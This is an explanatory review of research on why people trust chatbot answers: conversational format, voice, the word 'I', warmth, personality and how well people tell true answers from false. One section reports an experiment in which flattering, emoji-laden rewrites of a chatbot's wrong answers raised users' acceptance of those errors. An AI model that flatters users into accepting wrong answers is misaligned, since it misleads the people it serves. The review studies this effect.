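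On the other hand, people may talk to a chatbot without taking it at its word. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explores the idea that such exchanges involve make-believe, and connects chatbots with the philosophy of scientific instruments. Someone could play along in this way and still treat the answer like a reading on a dial, by asking how often the device is right.

The presumption may also wear off. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) describes how people usually attribute good faith to a conversation partner and build a shared understanding with them. It reports finding less and less of that understanding as the researchers kept probing ChatGPT, and concludes that ChatGPT was less reliable than its fluency had led them to expect. A model that sustained a long conversation better than the 2023 ChatGPT would give users less reason to drop the presumption, even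 if its facts were no more accurate.

Social presence does not always make a system more persuasive either. *Does humanization or machinization make the IoT persuasive?* (2022), a study of internet-connected devices, found that the persuasive effect of social presence reversed when the interaction made users anxious about AI. Gulati and Oliver speculate that companies avoid giving chatbots faces because users who felt observed would confide less and be less willing to accept guidance. If so, trust does not rise steadily with how human a system seems, and a text chat might be more persuasive than a chatbot with a face.

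### Lee's theory of when the source matters

Eun-Ju Lee of Seoul National University, who ran the 2010 experiment on flattering computers, published a theory in 2024 that tries to reconcile these two ways of trusting a machine. *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), an interview, discusses the puzzle behind it. According to the theory of computers as social actors, people respond socially to computers because they are inattentive. Researchers use the machine heuristic to explain why people respond differently to humans and machines. But people rely on heuristics most when they are making little effort, so inattentive users should show the largest difference in how they respond to humans and machines, while under the social-actor theory they should respond to both in the same way.

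Lee's solution is that the machine heuristic operates only when people are mindful of the source, which happens when something does not meet their expectations. As long as a chatbot behaves as expected, users respond to it socially. If it says something strange, they remember that it is a machine, and their beliefs about machines begin to affect their judgement. They can still rely on the heuristic without checking what the chatbot says.

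The heuristic could explain trust in two ways. A machine label might evoke the belief that machines are objective, which then makes the answer more credible, or it might raise trust only among people who already hold that belief. Sundar and Kim took the second view in their credit card experiment, while Zhang and colleagues, in their fact-checking experiment, treated the belief as something a label can evoke. In Lee's theory, the heuristic operates only when people pay attention to the source. On this theory, it cannot be the everyday cause of trust in a chatbot that behaves as users expect, although it might determine what they do when the chatbot surprises them.

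That fits replacement better than added authority, at least for smooth conversations. Lee said in the 2024 interview that researchers still needed to test the theory. It also leaves the direction of the effect open, because a surprising answer could make people think either "machines are accurate" or "machines miss context". As chatbots become familiar, fewer things about them will surprise people. The National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* raises the possibility that people are also developing separate scripts for machines. If so, they might keep in mind that a chatbot is a machine throughout an ordinary exchange.

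### Telling the explanations apart

The added authority and replacement explanations lead to different predictions about what changes when a machine's plain text becomes conversation. Ease of processing leads to a third set of predictions, because it doesn't depend on beliefs about machines or the feeling of talking to someone.

| Explanation | What should account for the gain in belief | Gain for a human source in the same format | Effect of a reminder that the source is a machine |
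|---|---|---|---|
| Added authority | Belief that the machine is objective and competent | Smaller | Trust holds or rises |
| Replacement | Social presence | About as large | Trust falls |
| Ease of processing | How easy the answer is to take in | About as large | Little change |

Researchers usually use mediation analysis to look for what explains an effect, dividing the effect into the parts that each measured factor accounts for. Suppose that chat raises belief in an answer by 10 points out of 100, perceived objectivity by half a point and social presence by one and a half points, the last two on seven-point scales. If each extra point on either scale goes with 4 more points of belief when the other factor is held constant, then objectivity accounts for 2 points of the gain and social presence for 6, leaving 2 unexplained. These invented results would favour replacement because social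 presence accounts for most of the gain.

Such a result would be weaker than it looks because the experimenter assigns the format but only measures objectivity and social presence, usually after participants have read the answer. Participants who found the answer convincing may then rate the chatbot as more objective and more present, in which case belief affects the ratings rather than the reverse. Experimenters can guard against this by varying social presence directly, for example by adding or removing a greeting while keeping the answer the same.

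The comparison with a human source is also complicated, because a human source already has some social presence and conversation may therefore add more of it to the machine. Deference to the machine could then rise more than deference to the human whether conversation adds to the machine's authority or replaces it as the reason for deferring. This larger gain would be good evidence of added authority if it came through perceived objectivity, but not if it came through social presence.

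People may also accept an answer without either kind of trust in its source. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports, from ethnographic observation, that participants were weighing what a chatbot enabled them to do against the consequences of an error, more than they were deciding whether to trust it. If conversation makes help easier to get, people could rely on a chatbot more without believing it is more accurate. Researchers who recorded only reliance could mistake this for either kind of trust, so they should also ask participants how likely they think each answer is to be right.

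### What "this is only a machine" would do

The way to make users more careful depends on why they trust a chatbot. If they believe it because it feels like someone talking to them, a reminder that it is only a machine should weaken their presumption that it speaks in good faith. But the same reminder could backfire if they believe it because machines seem objective. It would bring that belief to mind and could restore trust that the chatbot's human manner had begun to erode.

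Two experiments show that a machine label can make people more or less willing to disclose personal information. In Sundar and Kim's experiment, the label made people who believed in the machine heuristic more willing to give their card details. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot, and found it more emotionally supportive, when they thought it was human. Sundar's 2008 model would predict much the same difference between card numbers and personal matters. But disclosing something to a chatbot is different from believing what it says, so neither experiment settles how a reminder that it is a machine would affect belief in its answers.

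Lee's theory suggests that the effect also depends on whether users notice the reminder. A message that appears unexpectedly mid-conversation could draw users' attention to the source and lead them to apply their beliefs about machines. A permanent line at the bottom of the screen confirms what users already expect, and they may soon stop reading it.

Unlike a reminder that the system is a machine, a warning such as "This system sometimes invents references" tells users what to check and does not depend on their believing that machines are unreliable. Gulati and Oliver expect statements about limitations and error rates to reduce the illusion of competence, which would lower trust. Levine and McCornack found that highly suspicious people still leaned towards belief, which suggests that a general warning would not remove the presumption of truth. In truth-default theory, something has to trigger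 doubt, and marking a reference that the system could not find in any database would give users a reason to doubt that specific reference.

To compare these messages, researchers could randomly assign users to see a machine reminder, an error warning or no message, then show every group both right and wrong chatbot answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users accept 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones without a message, and that the reminder lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. Users who saw the reminder would then trust the chatbot less but be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

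## Whether the chat format makes false information more believable

Discernment is the gap between how much people believe right answers and how much they believe wrong ones. It falls if chat mainly makes people readier to believe errors, but not if chat makes them believe everything a little more. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to show people the same text in different formats and make some of it false. Anderl, Klein and colleagues did this with general knowledge, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero did it with health claims. Both groups found that people were worse at telling true from false in a conversational format than on a static page, although the evidence is less consistent for typed chat than for voice. Other experiments, which used only accurate text or matters of opinion, help show whether the effect has anything to do with machines.

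### The same answer on a page, in a chat and aloud

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In total, 1,222 adults in the UK judged short answers to questions such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. Three groups received identical answers in different formats. One read them on an encyclopedia page, another watched a chatbot type them out, and the third heard a voice assistant speak them.

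Half of the answers each person saw were accurate, and the others contained two to four errors. Some errors were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. For each question, some participants saw an accurate answer and others saw an inaccurate one, so the results didn't depend on which topics were more believable. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

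Participants generally rated accurate answers higher than inaccurate ones. In both experiments, they found the voice assistant's answers more credible than the encyclopedia's, and they were worse at telling the assistant's accurate answers from its inaccurate ones.

The typed chatbot's results were less consistent. In the first experiment (556 people), discernment was not significantly lower with the typed chatbot than with the encyclopedia (p = .212), and it was higher than with the voice assistant (p = .02). In the second (666 people), discernment with the typed chatbot was lower than with the encyclopedia (p = .029) and about the same as with the voice assistant.

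The second experiment used four of the first one's six questions. One of the two that Anderl and colleagues dropped asked how many bones are in the body, and people in both conversational formats had rated its accurate answer slightly below the inaccurate one. That question would have made the conversational formats look worse in the first experiment, so dropping it does not explain why the typed chatbot did worse in the second.

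The two results may differ only by chance, since a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily conflict. The second deserves more weight because Anderl and colleagues predicted it after noticing a similar pattern in the first. But the effect is small. Across all three formats, the influence of format on discernment accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

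In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, while the others saw generic versions. The names made no detectable difference to how credible people found the answers or to the effect of format, so people were not just reacting to a particular product's reputation. But they could still tell a chatbot from an encyclopedia, so the apparent source changed along with the format, and general beliefs about chatbots might have contributed to the result.

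When Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted information from each kind of source, participants rated online encyclopedias highest. Yet they found specific answers more credible when these came from the conversational agents. If the chat format made the answers more believable, the reason was probably not a belief that chatbots are more trustworthy.

### What might explain the effect

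Anderl and colleagues also asked participants how easy the information was to understand. On a seven-point scale, the typed chatbot averaged 5.95 and the encyclopedia 5.97 in the first experiment, and 5.77 and 5.90 in the second. Neither difference was significant. Participants found the voice assistant harder to understand than the chatbot or the encyclopedia. Ease of understanding therefore doesn't explain why they found conversational answers more credible. Participants also reported making about the same mental effort in all three formats, although people may be poor judges of how carefully they read.

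The typed chatbot did create more social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, than the encyclopedia. It averaged 3.72 against 2.49 in the first experiment, and 3.53 against 2.56 in the second. Even the chatbot's scores were below the midpoint of 4, so few people can have felt a strong social presence. But people who felt more of it also found the answers more credible. In both experiments, mediation analysis showed a significant indirect link from conversational format to credibility through social presence.

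This only partly supports the replacement explanation, in which people come to believe a chatbot as they would a person. Adding social presence, ease of understanding and enjoyment to the analysis barely reduced the remaining effect of format. Anderl and colleagues suggest that these influences may have cancelled each other out, since the conversational agents gained credibility through social presence but lost some by being harder to understand. They measured social presence instead of varying it, so something else might have raised both presence and credibility.

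The analysis also concerned how credible people found the answers in general, not how well they told accurate answers from false ones. Participants rated social presence once, after seeing all the answers. Someone who felt more of it might have believed every answer slightly more and still noticed errors just as well. This leaves unexplained why errors in particular should be easier to believe in a conversation.

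### Health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested claims that circulate online. The 405 Polish-speaking participants each read two true and two false health texts, chosen from a fact-checking service's verdicts. The true texts said that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. The false texts promoted urine therapy and said that 80% of people with high blood pressure do not need medication.

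Participants saw all four texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum, and rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5. The gaps in the table measure discernment and are based on unrounded averages.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

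The format did not significantly change how people rated the true claims. But they rated the false ones about 0.4 points higher in the ChatGPT format than in the article, and about 0.7 points higher in the forum than in the article. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was just over half as large for ChatGPT as for the article, and even smaller for the forum. The average rating of false claims stayed below the neutral midpoint of 3 in every format, so conversation made people reject the false claims less firmly but did not, on average, persuade them that the claims were credible.

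This does not show in the average credibility scores. Over all four claims, ChatGPT scored 2.82 and the article 2.67, which is not a significant difference. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had predicted that people would find the ChatGPT texts more credible overall, but the results did not support this.

In this experiment, conversation raised credibility ratings for false claims but not for true ones. If it had raised both, it might still have helped people who use a mostly accurate chatbot. Participants did not have to act on what they read, so the ratings don't measure how many more people would have followed the false advice.

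The experiment is less well controlled than Anderl and colleagues' because no claim appeared in both a true and a false version. The false claims were also less familiar to participants, who rated their novelty at 4.54 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for the true ones. There were only two claims of each kind, so the results could mean that conversation makes people more willing to believe unfamiliar or strange claims, true or false.

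The screenshots also differed in more than conversational style. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the forum had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise. The username might explain part of the forum's lead over ChatGPT. The sample was 80% female, and more than two thirds of the initial responses came from a university's participant pool, whose members took part for course credit. The effect might be larger or smaller in other groups.

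### When all the information is accurate

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no effect of format. They showed 606 English speakers texts on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person saw all four texts in one format, either the ChatGPT interface, a Wikipedia page or plain text. Participants rated the texts about equally competent, trustworthy, clear and engaging in all three formats. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in each.

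Anderl and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the effect disappears when ChatGPT's conversational nature is less noticeable. Huschens and colleagues used still images, which don't show a reply appearing on the screen. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found a clear difference for false claims.

The accuracy of the texts is a better explanation. Huschens and colleagues took half of the texts from Wikipedia, had ChatGPT write the others, and found no major mistakes in the ChatGPT texts when they checked them. In the Polish experiment, format made no difference to true claims either. So the two sets of results are consistent if a still image of a chat mainly affects how people judge false information. The high ratings also left little room for any format to do better. Huschens and colleagues' result is evidence against a chat layout making everything more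 believable, but they didn't test whether it makes errors more believable.

Participants found the ChatGPT-written texts clearer and more engaging than the Wikipedia ones and read them faster, but did not rate them as more competent or trustworthy. At least for accurate encyclopedia-style text, these results do not support the argument that people take articulate language as a sign of competence.

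### A chatbot against a human scientist

In February 2024, researchers in Germany tested whether a conversational format makes a machine seem less objective. They asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants saw the same information from either a chatbot called "ChatAI" or a human scientist on a site called "Science Chat". It appeared either gradually, as a chat with typing indicators, or all at once under headings.

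The researchers expected the chatbot to seem more objective than the scientist, and participants to trust it more for that reason. They also predicted that an unfolding chat would make either source seem less objective. Their reasoning resembled the displacement argument that people judge a conversational machine by human standards.

Both predictions were wrong. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 versus 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 versus 4.96). They also thought the scientist was more objective (a standardised effect of β = .18, where 0 means no relationship). Unfolding chat made the source seem more objective, not less, by about the same amount (β = .19). It also made the information seem more credible and its source more trustworthy.

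The effect of format did not differ significantly between the two sources (β = −.05, p = .119). If anything, the signs of the estimates suggest that the chatbot gained slightly more from unfolding than the scientist did. The displacement argument requires the opposite, that a conversational format harms a machine more, or helps it less, than it does a human. The non-significant result does not prove that the gains were equal, because even an experiment of this size could miss a small difference.

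The result contradicts the prediction that people judge a machine as less objective in a chat than on a static page. It is weaker evidence about the machine heuristic itself, because participants hardly distinguished objectivity from credibility (the two ratings were related at β = .86). People who found the unfolding exchange more convincing may simply have rated it higher on everything.

The scientist's lead is also the opposite of what the positive machine heuristic would predict. The researchers suggest that the negative heuristic may explain this, because people may think machines are poor at interpretation and evaluation, and the text ended by recommending the sunscreen. Participants also had few strong feelings about the topic, and all the information was accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether unfolding chat makes false information easier to believe.

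### Why an unfolding answer might seem better

An answer that appears gradually resembles a person talking, but it may also seem better for other reasons. Compar:IA, a public chatbot service in France, provides evidence from ordinary use. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models side by side and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, to save money, the service replaced some new answers, chosen at random, with stored ones that the same model had already given to the same question. A new answer took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish appearing, while a stored one took 0.3 seconds.

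Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that, among answers to the same question, showing a stored answer almost at once rather than gradually reduced its chance of winning a vote by about 26 percentage points, excluding ties. The wording was not responsible, because the difference remained among 265 texts that had received votes both ways. The same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

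Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect, and 23 points less likely to call it complete, when it appeared all at once than when the same text appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so their result doesn't show whether people overlooked errors in the gradual text or doubted correct answers that appeared at once.

All the answers came from machines in a chat window, so neither a human source nor a friendlier style explains the difference. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations that don't require the chatbot to seem human. People may value an answer more when they can see work going into it, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. The effect also depended on how the neighbouring answer appeared. An instant answer received 3.0 percentage points fewer thumbs-up reactions when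 the other answer appeared gradually, but only 1.4 points fewer when both were instant.

An earlier experiment helps separate pace from human-likeness. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing with AI tools that produced text at different speeds. Participants gave the highest ratings for quality and reading comfort to text that appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than people usually read. Text at 160 words a minute, slightly faster than people type, also seemed more human-like but was rated lower for quality. If people thought well of unfolding text mainly because it seemed human, the slower speed should have done about as well.

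The German researchers' result may therefore be due more to pace or visible effort than to conversation. These could also explain part of Anderl and colleagues' result, since people watched the chatbot type but saw the encyclopedia page all at once. They cannot explain the Polish result, because nothing moved on the screen in that experiment and people still rated false claims higher in the ChatGPT and forum formats.

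### Does the source have to be a machine?

The Polish and German experiments suggest that the effect of a conversational format is not specific to machines. In the Polish experiment, participants rated false claims as more believable in a forum, where posts appeared to come from people, than in the ChatGPT conversation. In the German experiment, text that appeared gradually made the scientist seem more objective too.

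In another experiment, reported in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 people in Israel yes-or-no questions about public policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either read short paragraphs by a human or a GPT-4 chatbot, or discussed the questions live with one or the other on Telegram. They knew in advance whether their partner was a human or a chatbot.

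Participants changed 18.4% of their answers after reading the chatbot's paragraphs and 19.2% after talking to it. Those with human partners changed 21.2% and 23.6%, respectively. Conversation thus added 0.8 percentage points for the chatbot and 2.4 for the human. With only 50 people in each group, this 1.6-point difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. Havin and Kleinman also had no group that answered the questions twice without any discussion, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

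The table shows which combinations of source and format each group of researchers tested, counting encyclopedias and news articles as human sources.

| Experiment | Machine, plain | Machine, conversational | Human, plain | Human, conversational | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
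| Huschens and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German sunscreen experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Havin and Kleinman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, opinions only |

The two experiments with all four combinations did not include true and false statements of fact, and the experiments that measured discernment did not include a machine that presented its answers as a plain page. Chat may therefore reduce discernment either more or less for machines than for humans. But the existing results can be explained without a special effect for machines, and the forum's results would be surprising if the effect depended on the source being a machine.

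These results fit the explanation that conversation makes any source more believable. Social presence could still play a part, because a reader may feel more strongly that someone is there when reading a forum post than an article. The results are harder to reconcile with the added-authority explanation, which predicts a smaller gain for human sources.

### Watching a chat and taking part in one

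Apart from Havin and Kleinman's participants and the visitors to compar:IA, the people in these experiments only looked at or listened to an exchange. Anderl and colleagues argue that conversation should affect people more when they take part, because they would feel more social presence. But people who take part can also ask for a source or question a strange claim, which could make them less likely to believe false information. Both effects are plausible, and research on persuasion provides only indirect evidence about which is larger.

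*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that live conversation changed the political attitudes of UK adults more than a 200-word message written by the same AI model. The effect was 41% larger with GPT-4o and 52% larger with GPT-4.5. Conversation moved opinions by roughly 10 percentage points and the message by roughly 7. But the conversations lasted two to ten turns, which gave the AI room to make more arguments and answer the person's objections, so the extra persuasion may have come from what the AI said and not from the format.

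Conversation seems to have less of an advantage over a single message when the message addresses the person's own reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with 903 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue with an AI about the theory and by 11.8 points after one tailored message from the AI. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to an AI about something unrelated. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

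What the AI said mattered more. In an earlier experiment with 1,290 people, a dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Participants were apparently responding to evidence and not only to the conversation. However, the AI was arguing against false beliefs, and people who respond to good evidence may still fail to notice when a chatbot invents evidence.

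Live conversation protects people from errors only if they use it to check what they are told. None of the participants in Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' 2023 study did so, although people with more experience of chatbots may. Researchers could test this by letting some people freely question a chatbot about its answers, some of which are wrong, while others only read the exchanges, and then comparing how well each group tells right answers from wrong ones.

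## Whether a voice, the word "I" and a warm tone make errors easier to accept

Unlike the encyclopedia page in Anderl and colleagues' experiments, the voice assistant both spoke and answered in turns. Other chatbots call themselves "I", praise the user's question or sound worried. These human-like cues may not all have the same effect. A spoken answer might be harder to go back over, for example, while praise might make an answer feel awkward to reject. Researchers have to vary the cues separately to find out which ones make errors easier to accept, but most experiments that do so show people only accurate answers or ask them only for ratings.

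### A voice

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), the linguist Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 US adults put 20 prepared questions to what looked like a language model. The questions were about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and included whether it was all right to take Topamax with Tylenol. All participants read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Separately, the answers began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest, but were otherwise the same. Participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky an error would be and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated how trustworthy and how human-like the system was.

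People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less inclined to check its answers. A researcher who asked only about trust would therefore have missed the voice's effect on how accurate people thought the answers were.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, re-analysed data from 1,485 of the same participants. The voice raised the human-likeness score by at most about half a point out of 25 and made higher accuracy ratings slightly more likely. Both effects were similar in every age group.

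All of the answers in Cohn and colleagues' study were accurate, so the higher accuracy ratings were an improvement. The study did not test whether a voice also makes false answers more believable, which would be harmful. The voice assistant in Anderl and colleagues' experiments reduced discernment, but its users had no text, while Cohn's participants could also read the answers and go back over a suspicious sentence. Researchers could test whether the voice itself or the lack of text lowers discernment by adding a voice to written answers, some of them false.

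It is also unclear how far the voice made the system seem human. The human-likeness score combined five ratings, one of which was how competent the system seemed. When Cohn and colleagues analysed the five separately in 2026, the voice raised ratings of competence and of being human-like rather than machine-like, though neither difference remained significant after they adjusted for education, race and gender. The voice had no detectable effect on how natural, lifelike or conscious the system seemed. In written comments, people who had heard the voice were more likely to mention whether the system seemed robotic, which suggests that a synthetic voice can remind people they are using a machine as well as make it seem human.

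Participants also said yes or no to whether the system was unbiased, a question close to perceived objectivity. Answers differed between generations, but Cohn and colleagues reported no effect of the voice or of "I". A single yes-or-no question is a crude measure, but the answers provide no evidence that either cue weakened or strengthened the machine heuristic.

### The word "I"

In the 2024 experiment, using "I" did not make the system seem more human-like, and it had no effect on overall trustworthiness or on the average accuracy rating. There had been good reasons to expect an effect. Nass and Moon had listed the absence of "I" among the ways people know that a computer is not human, and Apple's guidance for Siri, its voice assistant, told developers to avoid personal pronouns.

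*Believing Anthropomorphism* does report effects on two of the five topics. When the system used "I", participants rated its medication answers as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its career answers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" might have suggested an expert when the topic was medication and a personal opinion when it was careers. The results are almost the reverse of what Sundar's 2008 model implies. Sundar expected a human-like manner to help most with personal matters, and choosing a career is more personal than looking up a drug.

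The evidence for these two effects is weak. Even for medication, the effect of "I" on perceived accuracy was about half as large as the voice's small overall effect. Each topic had four questions, so one or two unusual questions could have produced the pattern. The 2026 re-analysis allowed for differences between individual questions. It confirmed that the voice raised accuracy ratings, but Cohn and colleagues reported no effect of "I" for any topic.

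Participants may have stopped noticing the word "I", because it appeared 20 times in the same opening phrase, "Here's what I found". A chatbot that uses "I" to give an opinion or to hedge, as in "I'm not sure", gives users more reason to notice it. The result is therefore good evidence about that opening phrase but weaker evidence about the first person in general.

### A warm tone when the chatbot is wrong

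Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether warmth makes people accept errors. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and gave them a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India, but the chatbot sometimes gave the *Anopheles* mosquito as the answer.

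The chatbot's answer to each question was on the page from the start. Half the participants saw it in a neutral style. The others saw the same answer rewritten by the model with emotional words and emojis. This version opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

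When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one (p = .030). The warm version doubled the estimated odds of agreement, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this happened when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right (a coefficient of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for wrong answers), though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). The similar estimates suggest that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even this is uncertain, because the effect across all six questions was smaller and not significant (p = .077).

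If people become more likely to accept all answers, they can still get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because acceptance of right answers has less room to rise. For example, someone might accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If a warm tone doubles the odds of acceptance for both, that person will accept 89% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 22.

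Yet the warm tone had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

The estimates depend on statistical adjustments that could have hidden part of the effect. For example, Yazan and colleagues adjusted for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which participants rated after seeing its answer. If the cheerful tone raised agreement partly by making questions seem easier for the chatbot, the adjustment would remove that part of the effect. The study also compared two fairly warm chatbots. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the neutral one at 4.78 for warmth and the cheerful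 one at 5.66.

Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing, nudging them towards the chatbot when sources disagreed. That is possible, but some participants may not have mentioned the tone because it made no difference to them. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether a cheerful manner increases trust in machines more than trust in people.

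### Who checked the answers

Participants could use the whole web to catch the chatbot's errors, whatever its tone. Most either checked every answer or checked none. Of the 199, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none of them. Even when other AI tools are counted as outside sources, 28% never opened one.

People were no more likely to open another source to check an answer when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They also checked the warm chatbot about as often as the neutral one, so there is no sign that warmth raised agreement by discouraging people from checking.

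People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, although they describe it as an attitude that participants brought with them. By then, participants who had checked carefully might have found that the chatbot was often wrong and come to trust chatbots less. The same problem affects the finding that people with more trust accepted more wrong answers.

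Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate, partly because Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. A search could easily lead back to the same mistake. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil for plant diversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's list ranked Venezuela, the chatbot's answer, above it. Checking should work better when nothing on the web supports the error, as with an invented reference.

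People who made more use of other AI tools gave more correct answers, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore have come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools. People who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were also better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They did not check more often, but they may have been better at judging what they found.

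These participants were unusual at least in agreeing to install software that tracked their browsing. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about this requirement.

### Warmth, competence and personality

Other researchers have varied warmth alongside different traits, but measured only ratings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young adults, converse with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. They varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 people, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

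| Trait | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human without significantly raising trust. People also found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more. These differences suggest that trust does not simply follow human-likeness.

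Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came from raising it from the lowest level to the middle one. Raising it further made no significant difference. People apparently trust a cold chatbot less, but making an already friendly one friendlier adds little trust. Warmth also made the chatbot seem slightly more competent, which could explain some of the added trust. Kadambi and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct. People may have been sensible to trust the more competent versions, because those probably gave better answers.

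A chatbot's personality can also raise or lower its credibility. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot that recommended sights in Iceland, explained a spaghetti recipe and summarised a film. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers to sound high or low in one of five standard personality traits. On a seven-point scale, people rated conscientious answers as more credible than careless ones (5.57 versus 3.85), and agreeable answers as more credible than disagreeable ones (4.83 versus 3.81). But they rated extraverted answers as less credible than introverted ones (4.71 versus 5.34), and anxious answers as less credible than calm ones (4.58 versus 5.20). Openness to experience made no significant difference.

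All of these are human personalities, so what mattered was the kind of person the chatbot resembled. The answers also differed in content. The conscientious ones averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the conscientious recipe gave exact quantities and timings, while the careless one told people to chop up "a few cloves" of garlic. A reader could reasonably find the conscientious answers more credible whoever had written them. The disagreeable chatbot was dismissive, so the effect of agreeableness may come more from rudeness lowering credibility than from friendliness raising it. This would fit Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust rose mainly between the lowest and middle levels of warmth.

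The result for extraversion is harder to reconcile with Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Their warm chatbot was enthusiastic as well as kind, and Byeon and colleagues' ratings suggest that enthusiasm should have made it less credible. Yet people agreed with it more when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extraverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. The results may differ because looking at a screenshot of a recipe differs from answering a hard question. The effect of extraversion was also weaker, and fell just short of significance, when Byeon and colleagues used participants' own impressions of the chatbot's personality. People may also accept more errors from a chatbot even if they wouldn't describe its manner as credible.

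### Crediting a chatbot with intelligence or consciousness

If human-like cues lead people to see a mind in a machine, it matters which mental states they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and the other ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear.

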